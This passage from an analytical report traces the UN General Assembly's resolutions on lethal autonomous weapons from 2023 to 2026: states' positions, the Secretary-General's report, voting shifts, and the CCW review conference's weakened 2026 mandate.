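Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Pakistan gave more positive reasons, and four of the five mentioned wider participation. Argentina welcomed the chance to hear from governments that do not usually take part in CCW discussions. Indonesia called the draft a crucial step towards a dialogue that included states outside the convention. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, thought the group could benefit from "fresher views".

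Egypt had the most ambitious plans for the UN, and wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all members, to take up the subject next. It supported the two-tier approach and argued that an algorithm could never determine what is ethical, even if it could determine what is legal. Egypt blamed the slow progress in Geneva on states that resisted new law because they believed they could keep their dominance in the technology.

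Some states that wanted a treaty did not want the General Assembly to negotiate it. Argentina and Pakistan both favoured a new CCW protocol containing prohibitions and regulations. They saw the Assembly as a place to collect views and discuss wider questions, and thought any negotiations should take place in Geneva. Brazil wanted to wait for the CCW's meeting later in November before deciding what the group should do next.

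### Would an Assembly process weaken the CCW?

China, India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye objected that L.56 would damage the CCW. This is the most serious objection in the record because several of the draft's supporters shared the underlying worry. It holds only if the CCW in Geneva is the better forum, the draft would create a rival to it, and that rival would do harm.

The case for Geneva as the better forum is sound but incomplete. States that develop these weapons take part, and they send military officers and lawyers as well as diplomats. A group with that expertise can probably write more workable rules than the First Committee, which deals with dozens of drafts in a few weeks. But expertise is of limited use if one participant can stop the drafting from starting under the consensus rule, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blamed for the lack of results. Brazil's delegate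 gave a fair reply to the complaint that Geneva is closed, pointing out that observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations play an active part in the group, though they can do so only while no party insists that they leave.

It is harder to show that the draft created a rival to the expert group. L.56 requested one report and one agenda item, set up no working group, gave nobody a mandate to negotiate, and named the expert group as the main place for the work. The same session did produce parallel processes on weapons in outer space. Russia and the United Kingdom each sponsored a text with its own working group, at estimated costs of $3.73 million and $1.11 million. Uruguay, speaking for 14 Latin American and Caribbean states, complained to the budget committee that small delegations would have to divide their scarce resources between the two. Six of those 14 states had co-sponsored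 L.56, so they evidently did not regard it as the same kind of duplication.

The critics had a stronger case about where the draft might lead. Once the item was on the agenda, a majority could ask for more the following year, and Russia's delegate thought the intention was to move the whole discussion to the UN. In May 2025 states did hold informal consultations under the Assembly, though the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes a briefing by the chair of the Geneva group. Türkiye's concern about "a risk of creating a parallel and competing process" was therefore reasonable. The United States presumably saw the same risk but decided it could wait to oppose a parallel process until somebody proposed one.

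A rival forum could leave diplomats without enough time for both, and treaty supporters might stop compromising in Geneva once they had an alternative. Opponents of a treaty could also use the second forum as an excuse to do nothing in the first. Cluster munitions are a precedent. Brazil recalled that it had taken part in CCW negotiations on them and had stayed out of the Norwegian-led process because it considered a parallel negotiation inconsistent with strengthening the convention. The CCW never adopted a protocol on those weapons.

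Yet Brazil voted for L.56, as did Egypt and Pakistan, which had abstained that morning on the annual text on the cluster munitions treaty, partly because states had negotiated that treaty outside the UN. Austria's choice of the General Assembly was therefore an advantage, since a treaty process outside the UN would have faced the objections that Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan repeated in the same meeting.

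On 17 November, 16 days after the committee's vote in New York, the CCW's parties agreed a new mandate for the expert group, which showed that the vote had not caused the Geneva talks to collapse. Russia and India, which had voted against L.56, did not block the mandate. It gave the group up to 20 days of meetings over 2024 and 2025 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether that instrument would be binding. This was about the same meeting time per year as in 2023, but the task was more definite.

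It is less certain that the vote helped the CCW. Austria's supporters could argue that the prospect of losing the subject to the General Assembly made the CCW's parties more willing to agree. The timing is consistent with this, but the parties were due to renew the mandate that month anyway. They also did not authorise treaty negotiations, just as they had not in 2021, before the Assembly was involved. The evidence from 2023 is enough to reject the claim that any Assembly resolution must damage the CCW, but it cannot show that a full negotiation in New York would be harmless.

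### What a yes vote committed a state to

A government that voted yes endorsed several statements, above all that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems and that the need to address them is urgent. Other governments can quote those statements back to it. Voting yes created no new legal duty, so the government did not have to limit its own weapons, support a treaty or even send its views to the Secretary-General. The draft contained no guidelines, although Indonesia's delegate said that it "attempts to set guidelines".

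The resolution's instructions were for the UN secretariat. Like all other members, the states that voted no share the cost through the regular budget and were free to submit their views.

The 152 yes votes are therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. Human Rights Watch took the wide support for the resolution as a sign that governments were "prepared to take action", and called on the states that had voted yes to promote negotiations. But its own count of states that considered a treaty necessary was lower, at more than 100. Australia and the United States voted yes, but used their explanations of vote to make clear that they thought it too early to negotiate a treaty.

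## The Secretary-General's report and what followed

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs began collecting views on 1 February 2024, less than six weeks after the plenary vote. It wrote to all member and observer states, the ICRC and other organisations, and printed the replies that arrived by 25 May. The report by António Guterres, UN General Assembly document A/79/88, is dated 1 July and runs to 179 pages. The first 19 pages are the report itself and the rest are replies. It came out on 6 August, as Klare and Liang noted in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024).

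The annex contains replies from 43 individual states, counting Palestine, two groups of states, and the European Union. Fewer than a quarter of the UN's members replied individually in time, and only 20 of the resolution's 43 sponsors did. Others, including Brazil, missed the deadline, and the UN office put late replies on its website. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counted 91 replies by August, 58 from states or groups of states and 33 from other bodies. Because some replies were joint, the 58 represented more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch.

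Austria had gone to the Assembly partly to hear from states that could not follow the talks in Geneva, and the call for views had mixed success in reaching them. Kiribati, which is outside the CCW, replied, but only three African states (Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone) did so by the deadline. Governments that lack the staff to attend meetings in Geneva may also lack the staff to write a submission.

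Austria offered such governments an easier way to take part. On 29 and 30 April 2024 it held a conference in Vienna with more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Austria then wrote a chair's summary in favour of a treaty, attached it to its own submission and invited others to associate themselves with it. Twenty states, including Austria, had done so when the UN printed the report. Seven of them, including Armenia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Madagascar, are not listed under any other reply. The participants did not negotiate the summary, so a state's attendance does not show that it agreed with the text.

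### What the states wrote

Guterres summarised only the states' replies and named no state in the summary. He attributed most opinions to "several States", or wrote that "the view was expressed", without saying how many governments held each one. By the campaign's figures, 35 of the 58 submissions clearly supported negotiating a treaty, 47 supported prohibitions or regulations of some kind, and 36 supported a standard of human control. Twenty-seven described the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum. These figures count documents, and some governments contributed to more than one. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply and joined both joint replies. The categories also overlap, since Bulgaria and Chile wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in the CCW.

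States confirmed that they had no agreed definition. Several thought one would be useful, and several said they could begin negotiating without an exact one. Some wanted to exclude automatic air and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive and follow fixed rules. Palestine worried instead that a definition might exclude too much. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it acts "without human intervention", a manufacturer could avoid the rules by adding a button that the operator presses without thinking. Palestine argued that such a "nominal human input" should not count as intervention. This is a serious problem for any treaty, because most such systems let an operator do something after activation.

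Many states stressed the importance of human control over the use of force. They said the operator should understand the weapon and the surroundings, be able to limit the weapon's targets, area and running time, and be able to switch it off. Other states objected to a single standard for all weapons.

States agreed that existing law applies but disagreed on whether it is enough. Many supported the two-tier approach but meant different things by it. The United States used the term for the draft articles of March 2023, in which both the prohibitions and the regulations come from existing humanitarian law. Austria also wanted to ban some systems that target people, on the grounds that those systems violate human dignity.

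Many states considered the Geneva expert group the right forum, and several warned that parallel processes could cause fragmentation. Several others saw benefits in wider participation, especially if discussions elsewhere supported the group. The idea that the Assembly could begin treaty negotiations appears in the summary only as a view that "was expressed", which suggests few states proposed it.

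The submissions from Austria, the United States and Russia show how far apart the positions were.

| | Austria | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons concerned | Systems that select targets and apply force without further human intervention | Includes weapons long in service, such as Patriot air defences and some homing missiles | Only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons, "other than ammunition" |
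| Role of humans | Meaningful human control, including a moral and legal assessment of the effects | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the situation | Control by an operator or a higher-level system, with methods left to each state |
| New law | A treaty by 2026 | An explanation of how existing law applies | None |

Russia's definition might exclude the Harpy, since the drone destroys itself in the attack and many armies class such weapons as munitions. Russia's wording on control could also allow one machine to supervise another. Yet Austria and Russia listed similar practical measures, including limits on a weapon's targets, operating time and area. They disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. Austria wanted international rules and regular reviews of how states apply them, while Russia wanted to leave the matter to governments.

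Russia began its reply by welcoming the adoption of Resolution 78/241, which it had voted against. This was probably a diplomatic formula.

### Guterres's own conclusions

In the last six paragraphs of the report, Guterres gave his own opinion. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and wrote that international law should ban machines with the power and discretion to take human lives. He described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed".

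States had not explicitly asked Guterres for recommendations. The report's summary is largely balanced, as the United States had wanted, but its conclusions lean towards the treaty supporters. Guterres referred to "the need for new prohibitions and regulations" as if states had settled the question, although several had told him that existing law was sufficient. He had better grounds for reporting "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, since well over half the submissions supported such a standard.

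Guterres was more cautious about the forum. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible and asked other states to join the convention or attend as observers. He also encouraged the Assembly to continue its work and suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report. Human Rights Watch quoted his praise of the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions" while arguing that states should move to another forum and negotiate there, which Guterres had not called for.

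Stop Killer Robots valued the report for covering concerns that the Geneva talks had neglected. States wrote about the use of autonomous weapons by police forces and criminal groups, biased algorithms, and the danger of combining autonomous systems with nuclear weapons. Austria had wanted the Assembly to discuss these wider questions, and the report gave states a common document to start from.

### The resolutions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

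That autumn, states took up the suggestion of informal consultations and arranged, in Resolution 79/62, to hold them in New York in 2025. Austria again tabled the resolution. The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

Votes in the UN General Assembly shifted in both directions. Mali changed from no to yes, and Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates from abstention to yes. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, which none of them had done in 2023. All six border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and the war may have made them wary of new limits on weapons. They may also have disliked the consultations. A year later, when the text no longer provided for consultations, only Poland among the six abstained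 again.

Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, about half the UN's membership and fewer than had gone to Vienna. In Resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged further exchanges but did not schedule any. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed and called the text "a modest approach" meant to support the expert group.

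The plenary adopted Resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Sponsorship had become less European since 2023. The draft had 31 sponsors, including Austria, when the First Committee voted, but only eight of the 23 European sponsors from 2023 remained. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway had dropped out, and Brazil, Colombia and Cuba had joined.

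In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Yes votes in the committee had numbered 164, 161 and 156 in the three previous years, so Austria had kept a very large majority but had not enlarged it since the first vote.

The positions of some military powers changed more than the totals did.

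| Plenary vote | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |

The United States changed its vote, although the 2025 text was clearer than the previous two about keeping the work in Geneva. The United States had argued for this in 2023 and 2024, and Austria's deference to the CCW had helped win its support in 2023. But Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025. The United States also changed from yes to no on a related resolution about military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the US delegation complained this related text could lead towards global governance. The delegation may have had the same objection to Austria's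 draft, which now mentioned negotiations.

India moved the other way. The United Nations does not list it among the states that voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. A yes vote would fit the views India had sent to Guterres, in which it praised the expert group's conclusions and warned against "parallel mandates". China's abstentions also match its submission. It wanted to divide lethal autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and prohibit the latter, but it insisted on the CCW, on consensus and on the word "lethal".

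### Geneva from 2023 to 2026

The expert group's mandate of November 2023 required it to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Klare and Liang reported that delegations agreed on very little in August 2024, and that many then spoke in favour of considering a treaty in the General Assembly. Brazil's delegation said that consensus should not be an excuse for delay. By September 2025 the group had a "rolling text", a draft that it revised as the talks went on, and 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on that basis.

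On 5 September 2026, the 128 parties agreed on a text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News, described it as defining LAWS and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it "heavily watered-down". He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for new law, but his account is compatible with AFP's. Even a weak common description of the weapons was progress after twelve years of talks, though it did not oblige any state to do anything.

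Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference, 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Austria had proposed negotiations together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

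Løvold described how closed-door negotiations weakened the proposal. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by the last night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone from the text an hour and a half later.

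The parties finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left its legal force open. The omission of the word "protocol" matters more than the verb "elaborate". The committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime did produce a treaty, but the Assembly had specified a convention from the start. In Geneva, any party can still insist on a voluntary document.

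Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The decision goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to produce elements. It was still a clear setback for Austria, because the conference had dropped the commitment to negotiate that Austria and its six partners had proposed. Like Austria's ambassador in 2023, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy".

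### What can be traced to Resolution 78/241

The report and the replies exist because of the resolution. It also led, less directly, to the New York consultations, which Guterres suggested in the report and the Assembly arranged four months after the report's release. The resolution put the subject on the agenda too, though as one of many sub-items under "General and complete disarmament." Austria could have tabled another draft without that sub-item, as it had in 2023.

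The resolution also appears to have had an effect in West Africa. Sierra Leone wrote to Guterres that, after the Assembly adopted the resolution, it had offered to host a regional conference. At that conference, in Freetown in April 2024, members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) agreed a communiqué in favour of a binding instrument. Sierra Leone then submitted the communiqué for the report as the position of all ECOWAS members, which partly made up for the small number of African replies.

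Other developments would probably have happened anyway. Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026 before Austria tabled its draft, so his view didn't depend on the report. Austria had hosted conferences in earlier disarmament campaigns and would have had good reason to hold one on this subject, although the deadline for replies made the Vienna meeting more immediately useful. The CCW's parties were due to hold a review conference in 2026 whatever the Assembly did. The votes in New York may have added pressure for the text of September 2026, but the group's mandate already required it to finish its work that year.

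The fear that the Assembly would weaken the CCW has not come true so far. The expert group kept meeting, agreed a text and received a more ambitious task. Treaty supporters also kept compromising in Geneva, giving up one demand after another on the last night of the review conference to keep Russia and the United States on board. The Assembly's involvement does not explain why the outcome was so weak, because Russia had already used the consensus rule to hold up the group's work in 2022, before Austria tabled any resolution.

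The hope that Assembly votes would make the CCW more productive was also largely disappointed. By November 2026, large majorities in New York had backed resolutions on autonomous weapons four years in a row, but Russia still refused to negotiate. The votes put little pressure on Russia because the Assembly had never begun to draft a treaty and in 2025 had even stopped scheduling its own consultations. Austria had avoided creating a rival to the CCW, so Russia could block negotiations in Geneva without losing control of them to the Assembly.
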